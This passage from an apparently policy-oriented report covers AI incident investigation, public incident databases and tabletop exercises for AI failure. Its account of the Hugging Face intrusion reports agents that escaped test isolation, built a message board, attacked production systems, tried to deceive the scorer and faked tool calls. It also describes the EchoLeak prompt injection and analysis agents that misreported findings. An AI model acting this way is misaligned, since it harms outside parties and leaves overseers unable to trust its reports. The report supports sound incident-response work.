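**Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.

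**Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent did, and come closest to the incident. The agent may miss an input (observation), misjudge its significance (understanding), choose a bad action (decision-making) or carry out a sound plan badly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind.

In the Karsa case, the instruction to give one grid reference is a system factor. The ambiguous village name and the order in which the database returned the two results are contextual factors. The cognitive error is one of understanding, because the model had both locations and the request for Sector 4 but wrote down the reference for Sector 9. The repair differs for each group. The vendor can change the prompt, the headquarters can fix the database query, and new training might improve how the model handles ambiguous names.

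The framework also links each group of factors to the evidence that could confirm it. Change logs are relevant only to system factors, while user prompts and tool records are relevant only to contextual factors. Reasoning traces and the agent's actions can be relevant to all three groups.

Public information explains only part of the EchoLeak email attack on Microsoft's Copilot. From it, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the filters had failed and that an attacker could place text where the assistant would process it. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Fixing the first problem requires marking untrusted text more clearly, while fixing the second requires training the model to refuse.

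EchoLeak, the only case that Ezell and colleagues analyse in full, involved a single agent. Their groups do not obviously cover a manager's decision to restart a test or hundreds of agents influencing one another, both of which played a part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Investigators could also mistake a label for a cause, since "understanding error" describes what the Karsa tool got wrong but does not explain why.

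### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but some improvised a message board and found a way to get online. Between 11 and 13 July they entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

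Hugging Face published its own account in July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day. It is a joint report by researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

| | OpenAI's report | Joint METR and Redwood report |
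|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own systems, staff, models and training records, with help from advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits; no use of the main model and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Period | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Evidence | Security alerts, system records, and reviews of millions of training and test runs | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
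| Main causes | Impossible tasks, persistent agents, messages between agents, and training that had rewarded similar behaviour | Impossible tasks, large numbers of long-running agents, and agents' readiness to help one another |
| Agents' main aim | To find solutions to the test | To learn how the test's automated scorer worked |
| Tampering with records | No observed attempt changed the logs that graders or monitors see | About 7 per cent of transcripts contain some faked tool calls |

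On its first two visits, the joint team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team asked for more, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. To check for gaps, the team drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Any investigator who relies on records chosen by someone else could run the same check.

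Both reports blame impossible tasks, and OpenAI gives the stronger evidence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Impossible tasks and long working times are hard to separate as causes, because an agent with an impossible task never reaches a solution that would let it stop.

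The reports disagree about the agents' goal. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions, and Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the same. Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers they had to submit. However, the agents assumed in their reasoning traces that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had apparently never switched on such a check. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the agents' misunderstanding of the scorer helped cause the attack.

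The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The joint team used AI software to tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The software tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it put about 60 per cent in the first group and 30 per cent in the second. Many agents evidently had both aims, and the team calls the distinction ambiguous.

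The difference over tampering is more serious, because it affects how far anyone can trust the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, the joint team found tool calls where the record showed one command but the computer had run another. All were small, obvious tests. OpenAI's statement might refer to different logs or to a narrower set of attempts. The joint team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task, so the two reports do not resolve the difference.

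Only OpenAI's report covers the missed warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents posting on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to a test in which agents were again using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The incident response leaders had not grasped the significance of the message board.

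OpenAI calls the intrusion an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. That is hard to accept because, by OpenAI's own timeline, agents had been improvising message boards and probing for ways out since May. A CAST analysis would put more weight on 27 June, when people had the alert, the test and the board in front of them but no rule that required them to stop. As a corrective action, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

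OpenAI also tested its explanations by replay. In a new evaluation, agents with the instructions and software of its public products attacked outside infrastructure less than 1% as often. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The first result is preliminary, and the second comes from an easy test, because engineers who improve a monitor after an incident know what it needs to detect. A fairer test would use incidents the engineers had not studied.

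### What limits an investigation

The joint report's findings on motive rest largely on reasoning traces, which can mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to conceal the behaviour. An agent's actions are better evidence, so investigators could, for instance, compare which files agents opened first after getting into Hugging Face's systems.

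The traces were also too long for people to read in full. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages, overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. The researchers judged one summary substantially misleading because it described a deceptive act too mildly. They could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately false.

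Only OpenAI could replay the incident, and only in part. The company had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and says its own researchers could not use it either. That was sensible containment, but it prevented outsiders from testing any explanation on the model. Even with the model, a full replay would need tens of thousands of agents reacting to one another's messages in an environment they had already escaped once. Investigators could more safely give one agent a recorded copy of the board and see what it does.

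The joint team also depended on the company they were investigating. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. Wijk and colleagues say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting decisions.

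Defence investigators face a similar problem with secrecy. The Defense Science Board's task force released only a short unclassified summary of its Patriot report. An ally whose aircraft fly near Patriot batteries may need the part that stays classified. Intelligence agencies often write reports with a "tear line", below which the text is safe to share with a wider audience. Investigators could put the fault, the affected versions and the interim precautions below such a line.

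An in-house inquiry is fast and has the best access. OpenAI published its report 37 days after it found the connection, and the report contains embarrassing facts that outsiders might never have discovered. But a company decides which of its failures to examine. When OpenAI published, it was still separately reviewing its response to the early warnings, and the joint team was not allowed to assess that response, the safeguards or the role of training. METR had earlier argued that serious cases need independent researchers to lead or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder, and had listed the origin of the behaviour in training among the central questions.

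An independent board with legal powers could choose its own questions. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to hand over evidence. Even a board without such powers can improve on a company's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, examined a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service. It found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how a key was stolen and later realised that it lacked evidence for that explanation. Microsoft corrected the statement only after the board had asked about it repeatedly. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members.

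A transportation safety board often takes one to two years to complete an investigation. In that time, an AI developer may retire the model involved in an incident and change the software around it. A defence ministry could let the unit and the vendor investigate minor faults, and send deaths, unauthorised intrusions and repeated failures to a standing board. The board's members would need security clearances, the right to run the model, and the authority to decide which dates and questions the investigation covers. The in-house team could start preserving evidence on the first day, and the board could check the team's conclusions later.

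## Finding patterns across many incidents

Investigating the Karsa error can explain why one summary named the wrong village. Analysts need a collection of reports to learn how often the tool confuses places, whether other headquarters have had the same trouble, and whether the vendor's last update made things worse.

A collection of incidents can also show what testers have neglected. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 public records of incidents and weaknesses involving AI agents and compares them with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases. An attacker triggers the failure in every test case, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures without an attacker. A team that relied on InjecAgent alone would not have tested for these failures, such as a coding agent reportedly deleting a live database during a freeze on changes.

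### What the records must have in common

Analysts can only compare reports that contain the same basic facts, such as the system, its version, the date and the outcome. Kumar and colleagues require a source and a supporting quotation for each record, and mark missing facts as unknown so that nobody mistakes a blank for a "no".

The records also need a shared classification, by cause, by harm or by both. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database hosts several classifications but that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Categories also go out of date. A scheme based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other".

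A severity scale separates minor errors, such as misspelling a village's name, from serious ones, such as striking the wrong village. It works only if two people who read the same report usually give it the same grade.

Finally, analysts need a measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for an incident to occur. This could be the number of summaries a summary tool produces or the number of hours a drone flies.

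A pattern may still reflect how events came to light. In the registry, 54 per cent of the records on fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8 per cent for systems that ask a person to approve each action. The difference may not be due to human approval, because almost all the records in the approval group came from researchers who had demonstrated a weakness before it harmed anyone. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to draw a conclusion about autonomy.

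### Three public collections

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who submit mostly news articles for human editors to review. It had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk by the head of the organisation that runs it (McGregor, 2026). Several reports often describe the same incident.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups articles about the same event, and language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

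The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its records from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label them by risk, cause and severity.

| Collection | What it includes | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm and near harm | 1,460 incidents in the first half of the year |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards, as the OECD defines them | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the first half of the year |
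| MIT tracker | Records from the AI Incident Database | 1,600 incidents, on its current page |

The first two counts come from Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and the third from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

The OECD's figure is six times as large, but it can count the same event more than once. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later can become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues also found general articles about a type of harm among the incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. Removing duplicates and events without harm left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed months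 earlier.

### The national security view

The MIT tracker has a separate view for national security. It rates each incident's impact in five categories, which *Incident Tracker* (2025), a summary of the tracker's update of June that year, lists as:

- physical security and critical infrastructure;
- information warfare and intelligence security;
- sovereignty and government functions;
- economic and technological security;
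- societal stability and human rights.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact Framework* applies its ratings to the country that an incident mainly affected and also lists other affected nations. The Medicare break-in would presumably count as an Australian incident and score mainly under government functions.

Three more labels describe how new the threat is (novelty), how soon it could do harm (imminence), and how far the AI system acted without human control (autonomy). An incident that scores low on impact can still deserve attention because of these labels. For example, the first case of an agent copying itself to another computer would be new and highly autonomous, even if it did no harm.

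The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact* page counts 29 incidents in 2024 with an overall impact of 4 or higher, up from 10 in 2023. It also reports that the number of incidents attributed to fully autonomous systems had fallen each year since 2022, and that people controlled the AI in the large majority of cases. Its year-by-year comparisons end in 2024, so they are a poor guide to the agent intrusions of 2026.

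A language model assigns the labels from the text of the reports. Nobody appears to have published a check of the national security ratings. The nearest evidence is a pilot in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two expert reviewers classified ten incidents under five other schemes, agreed on final labels, and compared these with the output of eight models. With the original instructions, several models matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on three of the schemes. After staff rewrote the instructions for one scheme, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or beat that level on all five.

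Matching the two reviewers is a low standard on severity of harm, where their agreement with each other was only 0.31 (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). National security impact seems at least as hard to judge. The rewritten instructions were also tested only on the ten incidents that had prompted the changes. The tracker's pages describe its trends as indicative and advise users to check them with further analysis.

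Counts of rare labels are especially sensitive to error. If a model wrongly rated 2 per cent of 500 minor incidents as high, it would add ten to the count, as many as the tracker recorded in 2023. An analyst can reasonably use the view to find incidents worth reading, but the rise from 10 to 29 is weak evidence that the threat tripled.

### When more incidents mean a lower rate

Suppose an army's headquarters record 20 wrong locations from their summary tool in one year and 40 in the next, while use of the tool grows fivefold. The numbers in this table are invented.

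| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Summaries | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Recorded incidents per 1,000 summaries | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Share of incidents that staff report | 50% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | 40 | 200 |
| Actual incidents per 1,000 summaries | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The count doubles but the recorded rate falls by 60 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because with counts this size the true fall would probably lie between 32 and 77 per cent. A more serious problem, shown in the last three rows, is that a change in reporting could produce the same fall. If staff grow used to the errors and report one in five instead of one in two, the tool has not improved at all. An army could check this by having someone review a random sample of summaries each year, whether or not anyone had complained.

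Commanders need both the rate and the number of wrong locations. A falling rate suggests the tool is getting safer to use, but the artillery may still receive twice as many of them.

Mengesha and colleagues worked through a real case, chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm or fail to discourage it. They estimated that US users had 4 million conversations seeking support on these subjects in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Estimated bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of conversations fell from about 60 to 33 per cent. The estimates extend OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, they put the probability that use was growing while the rate of bad responses fell at 59 per cent, and the probability that the rate was rising at 10 per cent. They could not classify the remaining 32 per cent or so.

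The method starts with a four-part question: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. It worked badly for cyberattacks because attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported. A ministry that wants to know whether adversaries are fooling its classifiers more often would have the same problem.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

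Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for lists of incidents. Suppose an army's safety office records 40 incidents with an AI tool and the vendor's help desk records 30, with 12 on both lists. The safety office has caught 12 of the help desk's 30, or 40 per cent. If it catches 40 per cent of all incidents, and has 40, there must be about 100:

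$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are missing from both. These numbers are invented too. Even under ideal conditions, samples this small would leave a range of roughly 65 to 130 for the total.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Secrecy breaks this assumption, and the result can be too high or too low.

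Suppose there were 200 incidents, half of them on classified operations that neither office may record. Of the other 100, the safety office records 40 per cent and the help desk 30 per cent, which gives lists of 40 and 30 with 12 in common. The formula again gives 100, but this estimate covers only the incidents that both offices could record, and nothing in the two lists would show that there were another 100.

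Now suppose one list is a classified register and the other comes from newspapers. There are 100 incidents, and the lists again contain 40 and 30 of them. Officials work to keep the register's incidents out of the press, so only three appear on both lists. The formula gives 400 incidents, four times the true number.

Researchers who count deaths face the first of these errors. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used a more elaborate version of the method to estimate that existing records contain 53 to 72 per cent of fatal incidents. It cautions that when the same events tend to reach several lists, the estimate of hidden incidents is usually too low. More lists can help statisticians model this dependence between lists, but they can't help them count events that no list could contain.

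For the same reason, comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor would not give a reliable total number of incidents. Both rely mainly on news articles, so a widely reported incident will probably appear in both, and an obscure one will probably appear in neither. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates from 17 overlapping types of source, but they do not use them to estimate the number of undisclosed events.

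### What the press leaves out

California offers an unusually good test of press-based records because it requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database gained at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. When Abraham and colleagues used each series to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the results matched little more often than chance.

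The database covers more than California and was never meant to list every minor collision. But if the press had reported a constant share of incidents, the database would still have shown a similar trend, so that share must have changed. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper that sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes, therefore treats the stories as evidence of changing media coverage.

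Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between an event and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it, and then whoever runs the database has to find the report and judge it within scope. Dramatic events in English-speaking countries tend to pass all six steps, while slow or scattered harms often go undetected. Companies disclose few incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of companies listed with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent.

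Classified events are usually not disclosed, so they rarely reach public databases. The Karsa error would appear in one only if someone leaked it or witnesses saw the artillery hit the wrong village. The MIT tracker's national security view mostly covers public incidents that affect a country's security, so it provides little evidence of how often the AI systems of armies and intelligence agencies fail.

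### Intrusions during security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed unauthorised intrusions that occurred during security tests of AI models. The stated causes included misconfigured test environments and a shared testing partner. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face also happened during a security test, but OpenAI's report put more weight on impossible tasks and persistent agents.

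| Stated cause | What one company can do alone | What pooled records could add |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured test environment | Correct its settings and check them before each test | Whether companies make the same mistake, which would call for a common standard |
| Shared testing partner | Review or end its contract | Whether the partner's other customers are at risk |
| Impossible tasks and persistent agents | Remove the tasks and limit running time | Whether other models behave in the same way |

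The first two causes may overlap. If the partner supplied the environments, several companies could have described one faulty template as several mistakes. To find out, an analyst would need to know who built each environment, who was responsible for checking that it was isolated, and whether anyone checked. The word "misconfigured" could describe either a typing error or a contract in which each side thought the other was responsible for the network.

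The involvement of the same partner in several incidents also doesn't prove that the partner is bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm was involved in three of five intrusions. If it ran 600 of the industry's 1,000 tests that year, three is the number expected by chance. If it ran only 100, the probability of three or more by chance is below 1 per cent. A pool of incidents therefore needs a count of the tests that went well, which companies have no reason to publish after an incident.

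Disclosures made within three months also do not show that intrusions became more common. Other companies may have searched their old records after the Hugging Face intrusion, as OpenAI did. The pool should record when each intrusion happened, when the company found it and when it told anyone.

These cases also need a classification that separates the setting from the result. Kumar and colleagues record how an event came to light separately from whether it harmed a real party, because a controlled test can still harm outsiders. Filing everything from a test under "research" would hide that harm.

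### Pooling secret records

McGregor observes that governments use so much AI that they have their own interest in collecting records of its failures. He favours many databases that serve different purposes and share their data. There are at least three ways to share data from secret records.

An office with the highest clearances could read every report, look for common faults and warn units with lower clearances. This gives the best analysis, but the office would be as attractive a target for spies as a national hub of company reports, and some agencies would refuse to contribute.

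A second approach is to put a tear line in every record, not only in investigation reports, so that a short header can circulate. For the Karsa error, the header might read "summary tool, build 3.2, confused two places of the same name, near miss". A civilian ministry with the same build could then check its own summaries. But a few hundred headers could reveal which tools an army relies on and where they fail, so they would still belong on a restricted government network.

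Allies could instead keep their records at home and exchange only answers. Each would search its own files to answer the same four-part question, such as how many of build 3.2's summaries containing a place name gave the wrong location last quarter. If five allies each found two errors in 10,000 summaries, the combined result would be ten in 50,000. An ally whose number of summaries is secret could share only its error rate, but the others could not then weight it correctly. Events in joint operations need a common reference number, or two allies will count the same event twice.

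Intelligence partners usually need permission to pass on one another's information. Asking after an incident takes time, so they would do better to agree in advance that headers and counts can circulate. Allies also need to agree on which incidents justify an immediate call instead of a quarterly figure. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common criteria for moving an incident from national to international handling, while leaving each country free to respond under its own laws. A fault in a model that several allies use would be an obvious candidate for international handling, even if each had seen it only once.

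## How a tabletop exercise on AI failure is built and run

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which officials work through a simulated crisis in their own or assigned roles. It is the cheapest way for a government to find out whether its officials would notice the next AI incident, agree on who is in charge and stop the system in time. Studying past incidents may not show this.

### Types of exercise

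The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) is the US government's common guide to planning exercises. It separates discussion-based exercises, in which people talk through what they would do, from operations-based exercises, in which they do at least some of it. The table applies HSEEP's main exercise types to an air-defence headquarters whose AI warning tool has failed.

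| Type | What people do | Air-defence example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss a scenario with a facilitator | Officials decide when to stop relying on the tool | Whether the plan makes sense and people know their part in it |
| Game | Make moves under set rules, often in opposing teams | One team plays an enemy who exploits the fault | How the plan fares against an opponent |
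| Drill | Carry out one task | A radar crew changes to manual tracking | How long the change takes |
| Functional exercise | Run a command post in real time, with most movements simulated | Headquarters staff handle calls from imaginary radar sites | Whether the staff can cope with the workload |
| Full-scale exercise | Move people and equipment in real time, often across several agencies | Crews change procedure and fighters take off | Whether the organisations can work together |

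HSEEP has no separate category for wargames; its closest category is the game. Wang (2026) defines a wargame as a confrontational military simulation driven by the participants' decisions. The organisers of a tabletop exercise usually decide the events beforehand, while in a wargame what happens next depends on what the other team has just done. However, people use the terms loosely. RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* describes a tabletop exercise for 12 to 24 people and calls it a wargaming method.

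Organisers usually start with a tabletop exercise because it can expose a bad plan before anyone moves an aircraft. But players only describe what they would do, so one can say "I would ring the vendor" without having the number. HSEEP therefore recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises, which might start with a tabletop, followed by a drill at one radar site and then a functional exercise.

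### The "Day After" method

Several recent exercises on AI use a method that RAND, a US research organisation, developed for nuclear crises. After the Cold War, the US Air Force sponsored a study of how Washington might respond as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the greater Middle East, Korea and South Asia. A total of 239 officials, officers, analysts and journalists took part in at least one. Teams of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the president and went through three steps:

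1. On "the Day Of", something changes the nuclear balance, and the team advises on an immediate response.
2. On "the Day After", someone in the same scenario has used a nuclear weapon.
3. On "the Day Before", the team goes back months or years and considers which policies could have made the crisis less likely or less harmful.

Each step ended with a decision memo to the president. The third step came last because players who have just lacked a legal power or a piece of information can say exactly what they needed.

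The RAND team considered and rejected several other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. Questionnaire results would have depended on the wording and looked more precise than the sample could support. In a two-sided game, each run might have developed differently, making it impossible to compare the teams' choices. In a "Day After" exercise every team faces the same events, so the results are easier to compare. But because those events are fixed, even a wise decision on the Day Of cannot prevent the disaster on the Day After, so the method can't show whether a policy would have worked.

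RAND later used the method for attacks on information systems, as its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes, and has now shortened it for AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions that required no preparation. In each session, 10 to 16 people played the senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefed the players at the start of both turns. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, so players could assume that most of the world was unchanged. The "Day Before" step is optional in this version.

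The short format makes it practical to repeat a scenario with different people. Smith and colleagues ran theirs four times, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran another scenario ten times with 119 participants. Using notetakers to record the discussion is quick, but their notes depend on what they think matters. A team that writes a memo, as the teams did in 1993, records its decisions in its own words.

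### The plan being tested

Without a plan, players have to improvise, and Chatham House, a British policy institute, expects complete improvisation to be too slow in an AI crisis. Two papers describe what a plan for loss of control would need: *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) and a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

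The plan has to begin with detection. Wasil and colleagues would combine company reports, model evaluations, whistleblowers, monitoring of public forums and regular interviews with researchers at the leading developers. The interviews are the least familiar of these sources and perhaps the most useful, since researchers often notice a new ability before anyone has written a test for it. Somani and colleagues point out that detection currently relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including covert pursuit of misaligned goals and manipulation of human operators. These signs are useful to a developer with access to the model, but a duty officer in a ministry is more likely to see a strange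 login or a complaint from a victim.

The next part is the escalation threshold. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) explain part of the difficulty. Definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can regain control, and in US defence documents the phrase can also mean that an adversary has captured a weapon or that someone has lost secret information. They propose grading events by severity and by how hard the harm is to stop:

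- A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the utmost severity, such as human extinction.

They separate deviation from bounded loss of control by the level of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events. That works for comparing scenarios but not for a duty officer, who won't know the cost for weeks. A duty officer needs a threshold based on what people can see in the first hour. The thresholds below are invented.

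| What people can see | Who takes charge | First action |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks a rule but stops when told | The developer or the unit that runs it | Save the log and report within 24 hours |
| An agent leaves its assigned environment, or continues after operators revoke its access | The national cyber agency, with AI specialists | Cut the agent's network access within an hour |
| Copies run on computers that nobody can identify or reach, or essential services fail | A cabinet-level committee | Warn network operators and allies, and isolate affected networks |

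Under the second row, the cyber agency would have heard about OpenAI's escaping agents in late May 2026, about six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. It would also have heard about many harmless escapes, so it would need enough staff to close most cases quickly. For incidents that cross borders, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes eight criteria that officials apply in order.

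Another approach is to set thresholds for a model's capabilities before any incident occurs. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted the country's four-phase emergency system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) for AI. It suggests adding tests for dangerous capabilities and preparing a safeguard for each threshold. This gives officials more time, but only if the tests detect a capability before it causes an incident.

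The plan also needs legal authority to stop a company's system. Wasil and colleagues propose that within 48 hours of detecting a runaway AI research system, the government should halt its development, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. The Defense Production Act lets a US president direct parts of industry for national defence, but it is uncertain whether that would cover an order to stop running a model. The plan should name the law, the official who signs the order, and a deputy who can sign at night.

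Somani and colleagues consider ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but possibly insufficient, especially if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A plan therefore can't rely on a single safeguard. Much of the containment work has to be done before an incident, and Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires.

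Officials may use the plan's list of contacts before any other part. Wasil and colleagues call for a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and for a clear division of responsibility among agencies. The Medicare breach showed the need for these measures, because OpenAI's warning went to a general inbox.

Some of this advice is out of date. The 2024 paper relied partly on an executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report their safety tests to the US government. State reporting laws only partly replace it. The paper's main scenario was an AI system that speeds up AI research until its developer loses control and it attempts a takeover. Planners can now draw on smaller, recorded cases from the intrusions of 2026. The missing thresholds are still a problem. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety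 and cyber misuse* that, in exercises for German, Dutch and French officials, players without agreed triggers spent time debating what they were facing.

### Building the exercise

Suppose an air force uses an AI tool to combine data from six radar sites and warn of approaching aircraft and missiles. Its plan for the tool's failure includes a fallback procedure, a way to do the task when the AI system is unavailable or not trusted. In this procedure, crews read the raw radar picture, track aircraft by hand and report by telephone. They switch to the fallback when two sites have unconfirmed tracks within 30 minutes. This air force, its plan and the exercise below are invented.

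The organisers first choose the decision to test, which here is when to stop relying on the tool. They then write measurable objectives. HSEEP gives the example of a city that must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. A good objective for this exercise would be that the duty commander orders every affected site to use the fallback procedure within ten minutes of the threshold being reached. "Improve awareness of AI failure" would be a poor objective, because any discussion would achieve it.

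The organisers write the scenario after setting the objectives, so that every event gives players a chance to meet or miss one. Past incidents are the best source of material. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made US warning displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist, and staff discovered the error by checking the radars and satellites directly. The Patriot shootdowns illustrate another cause of failure, misplaced trust in software. The organisers should borrow the cause of an incident rather than the whole event, because players who recognise the event will also remember how it ended. For a failure with no precedent, Wasil and colleagues start from a threat, describe a plausible course of events, and then ask how the government would detect it, how it would respond and where it would fall short.

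The organisers also write down the facts that stay fixed whatever the players believe. Four of the six sites installed build 7.1 of the tool the previous evening. The update made the tool mistake radar echoes from wind farms for low-flying missiles. Nobody has tampered with it.

Nine people play, and most know something that the others need.

| Role | What the player knows or controls |
|---|---|
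| Duty commander | Can order the fallback procedure and launch fighters |
| Radar watch officer | Can ask for the raw radar picture |
| Systems engineer | Knows which sites have the update |
| Vendor's engineer | Knows what the update changed, but is on the telephone |
| Cybersecurity officer | Can check for tampering |
| Civil aviation official | Knows which airliners are due |
| Legal adviser | Has the rules of engagement and the vendor's contract |
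| Ministry duty official | Briefs the minister and the allies |
| Press officer | Speaks to the public |

A facilitator runs the session and two evaluators keep the record. The engineer has instructions not to mention the update unless someone asks or it comes out in an inject, a new piece of information that forces a decision. A good inject leaves at least two reasonable choices.

### Three hours

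The facilitator spends the first 15 minutes explaining the rules, including that nobody will be penalised for a wrong decision. Two turns of 50 minutes follow, with a ten-minute break between them. The "Day Before" step takes 25 minutes and the closing discussion 30. The scenario clock runs at normal speed during each turn and skips ahead 40 minutes between turns.

| Session time | Scenario time | Inject | Decision it should force |
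|---|---|---|---|
| 0:15 | 04:00 | The tool reports three missiles approaching the North site. The neighbouring site sees nothing. | Raise the alarm, or check the raw radar first? |
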